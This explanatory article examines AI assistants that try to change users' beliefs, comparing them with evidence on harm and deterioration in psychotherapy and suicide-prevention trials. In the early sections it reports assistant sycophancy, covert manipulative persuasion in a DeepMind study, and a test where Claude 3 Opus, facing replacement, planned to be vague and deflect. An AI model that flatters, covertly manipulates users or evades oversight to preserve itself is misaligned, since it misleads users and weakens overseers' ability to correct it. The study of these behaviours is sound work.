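# AI assistants that set out to change how users think: evidence on harm, consent and testing

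## What it means for an assistant to change how someone thinks

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can talk about almost anything, and some of those conversations change what people believe or how they habitually think. Sometimes the change is intended: companies build chatbots to treat depression, researchers have tried using them to argue people out of conspiracy theories, and a general-purpose assistant may coach someone through a quarrel or a difficult period at work. Psychotherapy researchers were studying whether attempts to change how people think help or harm them long before these products existed, and they developed most of the methods for finding out.

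Suppose someone types, "My colleagues all despise me. How do I get through the team dinner on Friday?" An assistant could answer the question without addressing the belief, by suggesting that the user sit next to the person they know best, have a couple of topics ready, and leave at ten. It could agree with the belief, and tell the user that the colleagues sound awful and anyone would dread the evening. Or it could try to change the belief. It might ask what happened this week to suggest contempt, whether anyone did something that doesn't fit, and what else could explain a curt email. Then it might propose a small test for Friday, in which the user predicts how one colleague will respond to a friendly question, asks it, and compares the response with the prediction.

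Questions like these come from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking treatment based on the idea that people's distress comes from how they interpret events as well as from the events themselves. A CBT therapist teaches the client to notice a thought as it arises, rate how strongly they believe it, list the evidence for and against it, look for other explanations and then rate it again. Therapists call the prediction about Friday a behavioural experiment. The client is supposed to end up with a habit they can use alone. Because some colleagues really are hostile, a genuine test must be able to confirm the client's original thought as well as offer reassurance.

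An intervention is a planned attempt to change how someone thinks, feels or acts. The thought test is a clear case because it has a target (the belief about the colleagues), a method, and a result meant to last beyond Friday. Tips on where to sit also affect what the user does, but they help with a plan the user already had.

### Planned change and by-products

An assistant that agrees with a user may change them more than the thought test would, even though nobody planned it. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others cannot be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and plausible, but over many sessions the assistant keeps endorsing the same account and tailoring its reassurance to what the person accepts. Other interpretations may then become harder to consider.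 They present this as a scenario to investigate, not a finding. They also point out that changing a user does not necessarily harm them, since advice often aims to change beliefs.

There is better evidence that assistants agree too readily. Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran an automatic classifier over about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what they should do in their own lives (*How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, 2026). The classifier found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, in 9% of them and in 25% of those about relationships. One common form was agreeing that the other party was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. The classifier was also a Claude model and may have miscategorised some conversations, and transcripts cannot show what users went on to believe or do. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare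 and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by an international panel of experts, cites several studies in which products that developers had optimised for engagement fostered dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs.

So calling something an "intervention" means only that someone planned it, not that its effect is large or good. The plan still matters because someone can disclose it, test it before release and let the user refuse it, whereas people discover a by-product only by measuring. The distinction blurs when a company measures a by-product, sees what it does to users and leaves it in place, because the company can then hardly call the effect an accident, even though it did not exactly plan it.

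### Who holds the intention

It is fairly obvious whose plan a human therapist is following, but an assistant's plan to change how a user thinks could come from any of four sources. What the user can consent to depends on which source it is.

The easiest case is a user who asks for the change, for example by saying "I always assume people hate me, help me stop." That user has chosen the aim but may know little about the method or its risks. Informed consent requires a capable person to understand the aim, methods, risks and alternatives and to agree voluntarily, so even this user may not have given it.

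The operator is the business or person who sets an assistant up for some purpose, usually by writing instructions that users never see. Those instructions can be benign. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a trial from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o some prompts that drew on CBT and goal-setting. Instructions can also give the assistant an aim the user would want to know about. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They instructed a model to argue for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health without revealing that goal. Some versions of the instructions told the model to use specific manipulative techniques, while others gave it only the covert goal and told it not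 to deceive anyone. The researchers explained everything to participants afterwards. A customer talking to a sales assistant may get no such explanation, and can't consent to the operator's purpose unless the operator discloses it.

Developers train habits into a model, and every operator and user inherits them. After measuring sycophancy, Anthropic wrote synthetic relationship conversations and trained newer models on them. In a stress test on relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 showed half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6, though Anthropic cautions that it cannot credit the drop to this training alone because many things change between models. Whether this was an intervention on users is debatable, since the immediate aim was to correct the model. Still, someone who types the message about their colleagues may now meet more resistance because of a decision other people made months earlier.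 A developer can publish its aims and let users ask for something different, but that is much weaker than asking each user first.

Training might produce a model that consistently steers users towards some belief or habit that no user, operator or developer chose. This could happen whether or not a language model can intend anything, which philosophers dispute. Bengio and colleagues note that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users. They also reproduce a test in which researchers instructed Claude 3 Opus to defend its goal at all costs and then showed it messages suggesting that it would be replaced. The model's written reasoning ended with a plan to be vague and redirect attention. This is a mixed case because the researchers supplied the goal and only the tactic came from the model. If a model did have an aim of its own, nobody could tell the user about it, so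 the user could not consent.

These intentions often occur together. A user may want help with loneliness while the operator wants a subscriber, and the user's consent to the help doesn't cover efforts to retain them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbot dialogues, distinguishes an assistant's stated intent, such as helping or informing, from a hidden intent, such as upselling or retaining the user.

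### Persuasion, manipulation and paternalism

Influence can be classified by how it works as well as by who wants the change. Bengio and colleagues define rational persuasion as influencing someone with honest and rational arguments, so that the person authentically endorses the new belief. They define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. A slightly more concrete definition, which is easier to apply, is that manipulation works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or hiding its purpose rather than by giving them reasons. Manipulation differs from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and from nudging, which changes how those options are presented.

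Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about where the boundary lies. In one hard case from the Google DeepMind experiments, the model had a covert goal but was instructed not to deceive. Participants did not know what the model was trying to do, so by the awareness standard this looks like manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues put more weight on whether the influence circumvents a person's capacity to reason, and a person can still reason about a one-sided but accurate argument. Yet they also say that rational persuasion needs transparent goals, which this model did not have, so the case seems to fall between their two definitions. The terminology is also unsettled. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) puts lying, pressure and technically true but misleading arguments in one category, and notes that people sometimes call this category "manipulation" but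 also use the word in other ways.

One rough test is whether the influence would still work if the user knew exactly what the assistant was doing and why. The thought test should pass, since CBT therapists routinely explain the technique to their clients. Flattery meant to keep someone subscribed probably would not. This fits the account in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), in which persuasion can work through reasons a person consciously evaluates, while manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions. Users' impressions are a poor substitute for such a test. In a US poll from May 2026, 22% of people who use language models said they had felt manipulated (Rainie and Anderson, *Human Purpose in Peril*, 2026). That figure leaves out anyone a model manipulated without their noticing, and it may include people who disliked an honest answer.

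Akbulut and colleagues think that manipulating someone wrongs them even if it leaves them better off, for instance with a true and comforting belief. They separate process harm, the wrong of subverting someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the influence succeeds and leaves the person worse off.

Paternalism means acting for someone's good without their agreement, with or without manipulation. A shopping assistant that plays on loneliness to sell a subscription is manipulative but not paternalistic, because it isn't acting for the user's good. An assistant that openly refuses to discuss the dinner until the user has completed a thought exercise is paternalistic but honest about it. An assistant that invents reassuring facts about the colleagues to cheer the user up is both paternalistic and manipulative.

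A well-meaning assistant still faces this problem. Bengio and colleagues note that training a model to promote wellbeing means weighing what users want in the moment against what they say they want after time to reflect. Our diner wants tips for Friday, but on reflection might prefer to stop dreading their colleagues. An assistant that acts on this more considered wish without asking is guessing, when it could ask in one sentence whether the user would like to examine the belief.

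### How many people this concerns

CTV News reported that OpenAI passed one billion active users in July 2026. By the autumn, the company put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 1.2 billion, according to *OpenAI*, a Polish news item from Press.pl. Rainie and Anderson found that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025.

Estimates of how many people bring personal troubles to an assistant vary a lot, mostly because surveys ask different questions. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of US adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and its *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) gives a figure of one in five for adults under 30. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) uses a broader category, "social, emotional and personal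 purposes", and finds that 27% of US adults use AI for these. Of that group, 53% seek advice on difficult situations with other people, as in the message about the colleagues. The share is larger among people who already use generative AI. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, describes a study in which nearly a third of adult users had sought some kind of mental-health help from it, including almost half of those in severe psychological distress.

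Counts of conversations are much lower than survey figures. Anthropic classed about 6% of its sampled conversations as requests for personal guidance. An OpenAI study put relationships, feelings and personal reflection at 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*. The two kinds of figure are compatible, because someone who asks for help with spreadsheets every day and about a marriage once a month counts fully in a survey but barely at all in a log. All of these figures measure the opportunity for an intervention, not how often an assistant responds with one.

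### Trials and questionnaires

If a thousand unhappy workers tried the thought test and felt better a month later, that would show very little about whether the test helped, because people tend to look for help when they feel worst and many would have improved anyway. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to either the intervention or a control group. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, so if they later differ by more than chance would explain, the intervention is the likely cause.

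A trial's control group determines which effect the trial measures. Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned 2,302 UK residents to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In eight versions the model discussed the participant's health, career or relationships, and in the ninth, the control, it chatted about hobbies. They measured mood and well-being before the conversation, straight after it and again two to three weeks later. Because the control group also talked to GPT-4o, the comparison isolates the effect of discussing a personal problem.

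Many therapy trials instead use a waiting-list control, a group that receives the intervention only after the trial ends. Researchers can then see what happens to similar people without the intervention, including how many get worse on their own, and everyone eventually gets the help. But a waiting list cannot separate the effects of the technique from those of attention and hope. People who know that help is coming may also put off doing anything else about their problem, which makes the intervention look better than it is. Once the waiting group receives the intervention, researchers also lose the long-term comparison.

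Many of the numbers come from two short questionnaires. The PHQ-9 has nine questions about symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, such as low mood, poor sleep and thoughts of self-harm. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals run from 0 to 27. The GAD-7 measures anxiety in the same way, with seven questions and totals from 0 to 21. Higher scores are worse on both, and clinicians often treat a score of 10 or more as a reason to assess someone further. A shift of a point or two may be measurement error, so researchers look for reliable change, meaning a change too large for such error to explain. Neither questionnaire measures whether a person's beliefs are accurate, so someone's score could improve after they wrongly decide that their colleagues like them.

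### Psychotherapy as a comparison

Psychotherapy is the obvious place to look for evidence because it sets out to change how people think, largely through conversation. Researchers have scored clients before and after therapy for decades, so they know that some get worse. Therapists also share one of an assistant's main limitations, since they usually hear only one person's account of events.

But clients seek therapy out, and they generally know that the therapist will try to change how they think. Someone who asks an assistant about a dinner may not expect that. Clients also tend to start out more distressed than the average assistant user, so they have more room to improve and possibly a greater risk of getting worse. It isn't clear which way that biases the comparison, particularly since many of the most distressed users already turn to AI. Anthropic reports that some of them have told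 Claude they could not reach or afford a professional. For these people, the realistic alternative to the assistant is no help at all, so a waiting list is a closer comparison than a therapist.

Therapy also ends, so researchers can repeat the questionnaire after a course that might last twelve or twenty sessions. An assistant is available every night for years, and with no last session there is no natural time to measure the result. A trial that follows people for a few weeks could easily miss the slow accumulation that worries Li and colleagues.

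A therapist is responsible for the therapy they conduct. They have training and often a supervisor, can notice that a client is getting worse and change their approach, and in many places can lose their licence for serious misconduct. With an assistant, the operator who wrote the instructions and the developer who trained the model are both absent from the conversation, and either can blame the other. A developer who trains a bad habit into a popular model also exposes millions of people to it at once, while a therapist's bad habit affects only their own clients.

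## How often psychotherapy clients get worse

In trials that report the figure, about one client in twenty has clearly worse symptoms at the end of psychotherapy than at the start. Among similar people who do not get the therapy, the rate is usually at least twice as high. Both rates depend heavily on how researchers define "worse", and researchers cannot tell from comparing them how many clients the therapy itself harmed.

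### What counts as worse

Suppose a client scores 12 on the PHQ-9 before therapy and 15 after it. In 1991 the psychologists Jacobson and Truax proposed what became the standard way to decide whether a rise like that is real. Their reliable change index divides the change in a person's score by the amount that scores typically move through measurement error alone:

reliable change index = (score after − score before) ÷ (√2 × SD × √(1 − reliability))

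The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread across clients. Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much of that spread reflects real differences between people rather than measurement error. Multiplying the SD by √(1 − reliability) gives the typical error in one score. The formula includes √2 because a change involves two scores, each with its own error. On a scale where higher scores are worse, researchers count a client as reliably deteriorated if the index is above 1.96 and reliably improved if it is below −1.96.

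If PHQ-9 scores have an SD of 6 and a reliability of 0.84, the typical error in one score is 6 × √(1 − 0.84) = 2.4 points, and the typical error in a change is 2.4 × √2, or about 3.4 points. The cutoff is 1.96 times that, or 6.65 points. Since PHQ-9 scores are whole numbers, a client has to rise at least 7 points to count as worse. The client who went from 12 to 15 has an index of about 0.9 (3 ÷ 3.4) and counts as unchanged.

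These values are realistic. *Exploring the Prevalence and Predictors of Deterioration After Low Intensity Cognitive Behavioural Therapy* (Perez Morales, 2024) studied 63,481 patients of England's public talking-therapy services, whose starting PHQ-9 scores had an SD of 6.14. The thesis uses slightly lower thresholds of 6 points on the PHQ-9 and 4 on the GAD-7. A small difference in the assumed reliability could produce that gap. With a reliability of 0.9, the PHQ-9 threshold in the example would also be 6.

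About 5% of people whose depression has not changed would pass the 1.96 threshold in one direction or the other, so among 1,000 such people, about 25 would appear to have deteriorated. Missing a real deterioration is more common. A client who is truly 4 points worse would show a 7-point rise only about one time in five. The PHQ-9 stops at 27, so severely depressed clients who start at 21 or above cannot show a 7-point rise at all.

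McAleavey (2022), in *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy for depression*, tried to estimate how many clients truly get worse by any amount. A meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many trials) had reported that 54% of depressed children and adolescents reliably improved in therapy and 6% reliably deteriorated. If changes follow a bell curve, those two percentages determine its average and standard deviation (SD). In units of the typical measurement error in a change, the average improvement was 2.23 and the SD was 2.70. Removing the measurement error, which has an SD of 1 in these units, leaves a true SD of about 2.50 (√(2.70² − 1²)), which implies that 19% of clients truly got worse. In the control groups, 13% reliably deteriorated, and the same calculation implies that 36% truly got worse.

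The 19% includes young people who got worse by a fraction of a point, so it measures something different from the 6%. McAleavey thinks any true worsening is serious, because patients should not become more depressed during treatment. By either measure, therapy roughly halves the rate of worsening.

Other trials define getting worse as a percentage rise in symptoms rather than by reliable change, and the choice sometimes changes the rate substantially. *Effectiveness of a guided multicomponent internet and mobile gratitude training program* reports an online trial in which 11% of participants got worse on a measure of repetitive negative thinking by the reliable change index, but only 3% did when the threshold was a 30% rise. For depression, both definitions gave 13%.

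### What the trials find

The main evidence on depressed adults comes from Cuijpers, Reijnders and colleagues (2018), in *Negative effects of psychotherapies for adult depression*. They found 18 randomised trials, containing 23 comparisons, that compared therapy with a control group and reported how many people deteriorated. The median deterioration rate in the therapy groups was 4%, though some trials had rates above 10%. People in therapy were 39% as likely to deteriorate as people in the control groups (pooled risk ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.57). On these figures, treating 20 people would prevent one case of deterioration.

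Most of the 18 trials behind this result were weak. They had 1,655 participants in total, and only three trials met all four of the reviewers' quality criteria, according to the National Elf Service, a website that summarises mental-health research. Another 271 trials would have qualified if they had reported deterioration, so the 18 make up just 6% of the total. The two sets of trials were similar in design and in the people they recruited, which is mildly reassuring, but researchers may still have been more willing to publish deterioration rates that looked good.

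A later meta-analysis, *The effects of psychotherapies for depression on response, remission, reliable change, and deterioration* (Cuijpers, Karyotaki and colleagues, 2021), included 228 trials and put deterioration at 5% with therapy and 12% to 13% without it. It used reported rates where they were available and estimated the rest statistically. The meta-analysis that McAleavey reworked, from an overlapping team, assumed a bell curve for its estimates. If the adult estimates in the 2021 paper share that assumption, and a therapy helps most people moderately but badly hurts a small cluster, a smooth curve fitted to the whole group would hide that cluster.

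Failing to improve was much more common than getting worse. In the 2021 analysis, symptoms fell by at least half for 41% of people in therapy, compared with 17% in usual care and 16% on waiting lists.

The gap is wider for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), even though many therapists worry that going over a trauma will distress people. Hoppen, Lindemann and Morina (2022), in *Safety of psychological interventions for adult post-traumatic stress disorder*, pooled 56 trials with 4,230 patients. When the comparison group received no active treatment, 0.83% of people in therapy got worse, compared with 11.08% of the comparison group. Against active controls, such as usual care, the figures were about 0.5% and 5%. A few months later, 2.77% of people in therapy and 7.85% of those in active control groups were worse than before treatment, a difference that chance could explain. Here too, researchers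 reported on harm in only 36% of the 157 potentially eligible trials.

Newer reviews still provide little data on how often clients get worse. Perez Morales reviewed low-intensity CBT, meaning brief courses built around workbooks, groups or websites, and found that only 7 of 44 eligible studies reported deterioration rates, which ranged from 0% to 5.5% at the end of treatment. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute and relative outcomes of psychotherapies for eight mental disorders*, pooled 441 trials but counted how many people responded to therapy, not how many got worse.

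When asked directly, a similar share of clients report lasting bad effects from therapy, though this is not the same as measuring whether they got worse. Jarrett (2016), in *How often does psychotherapy make people feel worse?*, describes a survey by Crawford and colleagues of people receiving therapy for depression or anxiety from the National Health Service in England and Wales. Of the 14,270 who answered the relevant question, 763 (about 1 in 20) agreed strongly or slightly that therapy had left them with lasting bad effects. People from ethnic and sexual minorities were more likely to report this, as were those who said they had not received enough information before starting. Informing people properly may protect them, but clients who had a bad experience may also remember the preparation as worse than it was, and a survey can't show which explanation is right.

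### Where "5 to 10%" comes from

Articles about harm in psychotherapy often put the share of clients who get worse at 5 to 10%. Perez Morales attributes this range to a 2013 publication by Lambert, a psychotherapy researcher. In *Does Internet-based guided-self-help for depression cause harm?* (2016), Ebert, Donkin and colleagues trace the term "deterioration effect" to Bergin in 1966 and cite studies from 1977 to 2006 that put the rate between 3% and 14%. None of those studies had a control group.

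Later writers apply the range to somewhat different populations. Jarrett uses it for therapy clients in general, while *No pain, no gain revisited* uses it for adults in clinical trials. *Divergent Outcomes in Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy and Pharmacotherapy for Adult Depression* says "perhaps" 5 to 10%, and adds that the risk appears higher in routine practice than in trials and for children than for adults. The figure is a reasonable rule of thumb for how many clients end up worse, but a poor estimate of the harm caused by therapy, because it includes clients who would have got worse without it.

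### How a lower rate can hide harm

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 would get worse without treatment. Therapy prevents 70 of those cases but harms 20 people who would otherwise have been fine, so 50 people get worse with treatment (30 whose decline it didn't prevent and 20 it harmed). Excess deterioration, the rate with the intervention minus the rate without it, is 5% − 10% = −5 percentage points. By that measure the therapy looks purely protective, although it harmed 20 people.

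The net effect is what a trial measures. Gross harm is the number of people the intervention made worse, whatever it did for everyone else. A trial cannot usually recover the gross figure, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without therapy, and quite different histories produce identical results:

| Cases prevented | Cases caused | Worse with therapy | Worse without therapy |
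|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 70 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A trial still sets an upper limit, because therapy cannot have caused more cases of deterioration than there were in the therapy group. On the 2021 figures for depression, therapy pushed between 0% and 5% of clients past the threshold for deterioration. In the PTSD trials with untreated comparison groups, it did so for at most 0.83%. These limits don't count anyone who improved by 3 points in therapy but would have improved by 10 without it.

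In *Can psychotherapy have negative effects?*, an advice page from Metapsy, a research collaboration that collects therapy trials, Pim Cuijpers tells patients that those who deteriorate in therapy would probably have deteriorated anyway. This explanation, the first row of the table, may well be close to the truth, but the trials he cites (5% against 13%) fit the other rows just as well.

Researchers have tried to estimate the gross figure in several ways, including looking for groups of people whom the average doesn't describe. Ebert and colleagues obtained the individual records of 2,079 participants in 18 trials of guided online self-help for depression. Overall, 3.36% deteriorated with the programme and 7.60% without it, but among people with little formal education the difference was not statistically significant. The overall result is therefore weak evidence that the programmes protected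 these users, who may have found it harder to apply written techniques without a therapist in the room. This doesn't show that the programmes harmed them, since real differences often go undetected in small subgroups.

Another way to find out whether therapy made a client worse is to ask someone to judge the cause. Hoppen and colleagues found just one trial that reported reasons for deterioration, a comparison of two group therapies for PTSD. Its investigators judged that the treatment was responsible for 73% of the deterioration in the trauma-focused groups and 33% in the groups that concentrated on present-day problems. They also checked symptoms from session to session, so they picked up setbacks that other trials, which compared only the start and the end, would have missed. At follow-up they attributed no deterioration to treatment, which suggests that the harm was temporary.

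In *Few negative effects of psychotherapy in a psychiatric day hospital*, 19% of former patients said they felt worse than before treatment. Of these, 60% blamed only circumstances outside therapy, so nearly 8% of all respondents felt worse and did not blame those circumstances alone. But people are not especially good at judging how they would have fared without therapy. A client whose marriage ended during therapy might blame the therapy, the marriage or both.

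The most ambitious attempt, a thesis by Perez Morales, used machine learning to predict how each patient would have fared without treatment. Patients wait different lengths of time between their assessment and their first session, and a model trained on those waits learned to predict how symptoms change in the meantime. Perez Morales then extended the prediction to the date each patient finished treatment and compared it with their actual score. Perez Morales classed patients who finished worse than they started as "iatrogenic" if they were also significantly worse than predicted, and as "chronic" if they were roughly as predicted. The thesis puts iatrogenic deterioration at 10% to 12% of patients and chronic deterioration at 4% to 7%.

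There are good reasons to doubt that low-intensity CBT harms one patient in ten. The thesis defines both the iatrogenic and chronic categories as requiring a reliable increase in symptoms, yet only 3.6% to 6.4% of patients had one, so the classification must have used a looser rule. Patients' starting scores may also have affected how they were classified. For depression, patients in the iatrogenic category began with PHQ-9 scores averaging almost 16, while those in the chronic category began at around 9. Prediction models usually predict that high scores will fall and low scores will rise. If two patients each got 3 points worse, the one who started high could therefore appear to have been harmed by treatment, while the other appeared likely to have worsened anyway. The method is worth developing, but a randomised control group would give a much firmer prediction of what happens without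 treatment.

### Routine care in Australia

Researchers running trials select the clients and supervise the therapists, so trials may understate how often clients get worse in ordinary practice. Australia's Better Access scheme has subsidised sessions with psychologists since 2006, and about 1.3 million people received psychological treatment through it in 2021. Pirkis and colleagues published a government-commissioned evaluation of the scheme in 2022. Allison, Looi and colleagues (2023) highlighted its figures on deterioration in *Could negative outcomes of psychotherapies be contributing to the lack of an overall population effect*.

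The largest dataset covered 86,121 episodes of care by more than 3,000 private psychologists. Depending on the questionnaire, clients got worse in roughly 10% to 20% of episodes and showed no significant change in another 20% to 30%. Clients with the mildest problems got worse most often. An analysis of two long-running population studies gave a higher range, 20% to 40%, and people who started in better mental health were again more likely to get worse. In a survey of more than 2,000 patients, only 3% said they had got significantly worse, but only 7.4% of the people invited responded, and respondents had to remember how they felt before treatment.

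Allison and colleagues think the deterioration may help explain why psychological distress and suicide in Australia did not fall after the scheme began. They suggest that offering therapy for mild problems might undermine people's own ways of coping and lead them to rely less on friends and family. If so, that would be worrying for AI assistants, whose users are mostly less distressed than therapy clients. But two features of the data could produce much of the same pattern even if therapy did no harm.

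The first is the evaluation's threshold, which counted a change as significant at an effect size of 0.3, or roughly three-tenths of a standard deviation. On a PHQ-9 with an SD of 6, that is 1.8 points, so a rise of 2 points would count as deterioration, whereas the reliable change index requires a rise of 7. Measured changes typically have an error of 3.4 points, so more than a quarter of people whose depression had not changed would appear to have deteriorated.

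England's low-intensity services also offer short courses to people with mild or moderate problems, but they count deterioration by reliable change. According to national figures that Perez Morales cites, 7.1% to 7.7% of their patients deteriorated, depending on the format. That is somewhat above the 4% or 5% in trials and well below most of the Australian estimates. The two countries differ in other ways, but the threshold probably explains a large part of the gap between them.

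The other feature is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be less extreme the next time. Suppose the average PHQ-9 score in a clinic is 15, the SD is 6, the reliability is 0.84, and nobody's depression changes. A client who scores 5 was probably having a better week than usual. Their expected next score is 15 − 0.84 × 10 = 6.6, an apparent deterioration of 1.6 points. A client who scores 25 can expect 23.4, an apparent improvement of the same size. If a rise of 2 points or more counts as deterioration and errors are normally distributed, about 45% of the clients who first scored 5 would seem to deteriorate, but only about 13% of those who first scored 25. With a 7-point threshold, the figure for clients who first scored 5 drops to about 5%.

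So the mildest clients would have appeared to get worse most often even if therapy had done nothing. The real rates are lower than in this example because most clients did improve. None of this proves that therapy was harmless for people with mild problems. To find out, researchers would need to follow similar people who did not get therapy, and the analysis of 86,121 episodes had no such group. A company that compared its chatbot users' scores before and after a month of use would have the same problem.

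### Harms that trials leave out

Unlike drug trials, which routinely monitor side effects, most psychotherapy trials haven't done so. Cuijpers attributes this to a long-standing belief that therapy could do no harm because it was "just talking". Researchers also disagree about what to record. Perez Morales cites two reviews of how often psychotherapy trials mention adverse events, which found 21% and 60%. Even trials that count every case of deterioration often have too few to learn much from. Ebert and colleagues note that most single trials are too small to detect a difference in such an uncommon outcome.

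Symptom scores also miss effects that bother clients. Rolvien, Sönmez and colleagues (2025), in *Help or harm?*, asked 94 people who had completed a six-week online programme for gambling problems about its unwanted effects. The programme used CBT exercises, videos and worksheets, without a therapist, and had reduced gambling and depressive symptoms in a randomised trial. Yet 18.8% of those who answered the question said it had made them feel to blame for their problems. Some felt under too much pressure (13.3%) or feared that they had done an exercise wrongly and become worse as a result (also 13.3%), and 7.1% said the programme had damaged their relationship with family or friends.

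Benefits were more common, with 64.8% reporting more confidence in their abilities. But the researchers could question only people who had finished the programme, and those who disliked it most had probably dropped out. These questions also had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many people would have had trouble with their families anyway. The complaints are still useful because several concern the programme's wording and pace, which its designers can change.

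### Noticing when a client gets worse

Therapists can respond to deterioration only if they know about it, and clients who are getting worse often leave. In the English data, about 40% of the patients whom Perez Morales classed as harmed had dropped out, compared with 25% of the whole sample. The Australian survey included 224 people who had stopped treatment early, which looks the same to a therapist whatever the reason. Only 28% said they stopped because they felt better, while 38% said the sessions were not helping and 30% disliked the professional's manner or approach.

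Outcome feedback is meant to catch deterioration earlier. Clients fill in a short questionnaire at each session, and the therapist can reconsider the approach if their scores worsen. Perez Morales cites work by de Jong and colleagues (2021) as evidence that this monitoring helps prevent deterioration among clients at risk of doing badly. It also reduces missing data. When someone drops out after four sessions, their latest score is still available, whereas a trial that measures people only at the start and the end may have no outcome score for them.

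A rising score does not always mean the therapist should stop. Facing a fear or talking about a trauma can make people feel worse for a while before they improve. In *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment*, a panel of experts agreed that short-term worsening can be an integral part of treatment and isn't necessarily a safety concern. They considered it a possible adverse reaction if, for example, it drove the client to drop out, and they wanted professionals to warn clients in advance, monitor them and support them through it. That requires someone who can tell short-term worsening from a failing treatment. Ebert and colleagues point out that early signs of deterioration may be much easier to see and act on face to face than over the internet.

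## Two large preventive programmes that left participants worse off

In most therapy trials, fewer people get worse with the therapy than without it. Two large preventive programmes had the opposite result. One offered online lessons to American patients who often thought about suicide, and the other gave classroom lessons to Australian teenagers, most of whom were well. Both took their content from dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), one of the better-tested treatments for people who harm themselves.

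DBT is a form of CBT for people with persistent suicidal behaviour and intense, unstable emotions. Therapists teach skills for tolerating distress, managing emotions and dealing with other people, and a full course takes a lot of time. One British service in the meta-analysis *The Effectiveness of Dialectical Behavior Therapy in Reducing Self‐Directed Violence and Suicidality* provided 48 hours of individual therapy and 120 hours of group sessions over 48 weeks, plus phone coaching. The full therapy works for the patients it was designed for. In a trial of 173 adolescents summarised in *Pharmacological and Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Non-Suicidal Self-Injury*, 44% of the DBT group had stopped harming themselves after six months, compared with 27% of those given supportive therapy. Six months later the figures were 49% and 30%. *Observational Comparison of Outcomes of Sandplay Therapy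 (SPT-SAFE) Versus Dialectical Behavior Therapy* reports that an analysis comparing treatments across 44 trials ranked DBT first for adolescent self-injury.

### Online skills for people with suicidal thoughts

The Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial tested whether health systems could get some of this benefit cheaply and for far more people. Simon, Beck and colleagues (2016), in *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, set out the design. Each week a computer program searched the records of large US health systems for adults who had reported thoughts of death or self-harm on the PHQ-9 "more than half the days" or "nearly every day". It then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

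- Patients in usual care heard nothing from the researchers and carried on with whatever treatment they had.
- The care management group received an offer of regular suicide-risk checks. Depending on their answers, a care manager recommended follow-up, for example within a month or within two working days.
- The skills training group received an offer of an online programme teaching four DBT skills: mindfulness, observing a painful emotion without judging it, acting against the urge that comes with it, and paced breathing. The programme used videos and worksheets, and a coach sent messages encouraging practice.

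The offers of care management and online skills training both lasted up to a year and supplemented patients' existing care. Between 2015 and 2018, researchers randomised 18,882 people at four health systems and could follow 18,644 of them. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022), by Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, reports that 540 people harmed themselves over 18 months and 45 of them died. The rates of self-harm were 3.10% in usual care, 3.27% with the offer of care management and 3.92% with the offer of skills training, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022).

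The researchers compared the groups using hazard ratios, which compare the rate of events in one group with the rate in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.29 means a rate 29% higher. Because they made two main comparisons, they used 97.5% confidence intervals, which are slightly stricter than the usual 95%.

| Outcome | Care management against usual care | Skills training against usual care |
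|---|---|---|
| Any self-harm (main outcome) | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |
| Self-harm leading to death or hospital admission | 1.03 (0.71 to 1.51) | 1.34 (0.94 to 1.91) |
| Broader definition, including some injuries and poisonings that doctors had not recorded as self-harm | 1.10 (0.92 to 1.33) | 1.17 (0.97 to 1.41) |

The main result for skills training only just excludes "no difference". Taken at face value, offering the programme to 1,000 patients led to about 8 more people harming themselves, but the interval runs from fewer than 1 to about 20. The evidence that neither offer did much good is firmer. Health system leaders had indicated that they would probably not adopt a programme unless it cut the risk by about 25%, a hazard ratio of 0.75, and both intervals exclude a benefit that large.

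The other two definitions help with a possible bias. Patients in touch with a coach might be readier to go to hospital after harming themselves, or to admit that an injury was deliberate. Health records would then contain more self-harm even if the patients had done no more of it. Simon and Shortreed (2021), in *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation*, explain that people have less choice about seeking care for severe injuries, so the narrow definition should reduce the bias from hospital visits. The broad one should reduce the bias from admitting intent, since it doesn't depend on anyone recording intent. The estimate stayed about as high with the narrow definition, though there were too few events to rule out chance, and fell to 1.17 with the broad one. Either some of the original excess came from differences in recording,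 or accidental injuries diluted a real effect.

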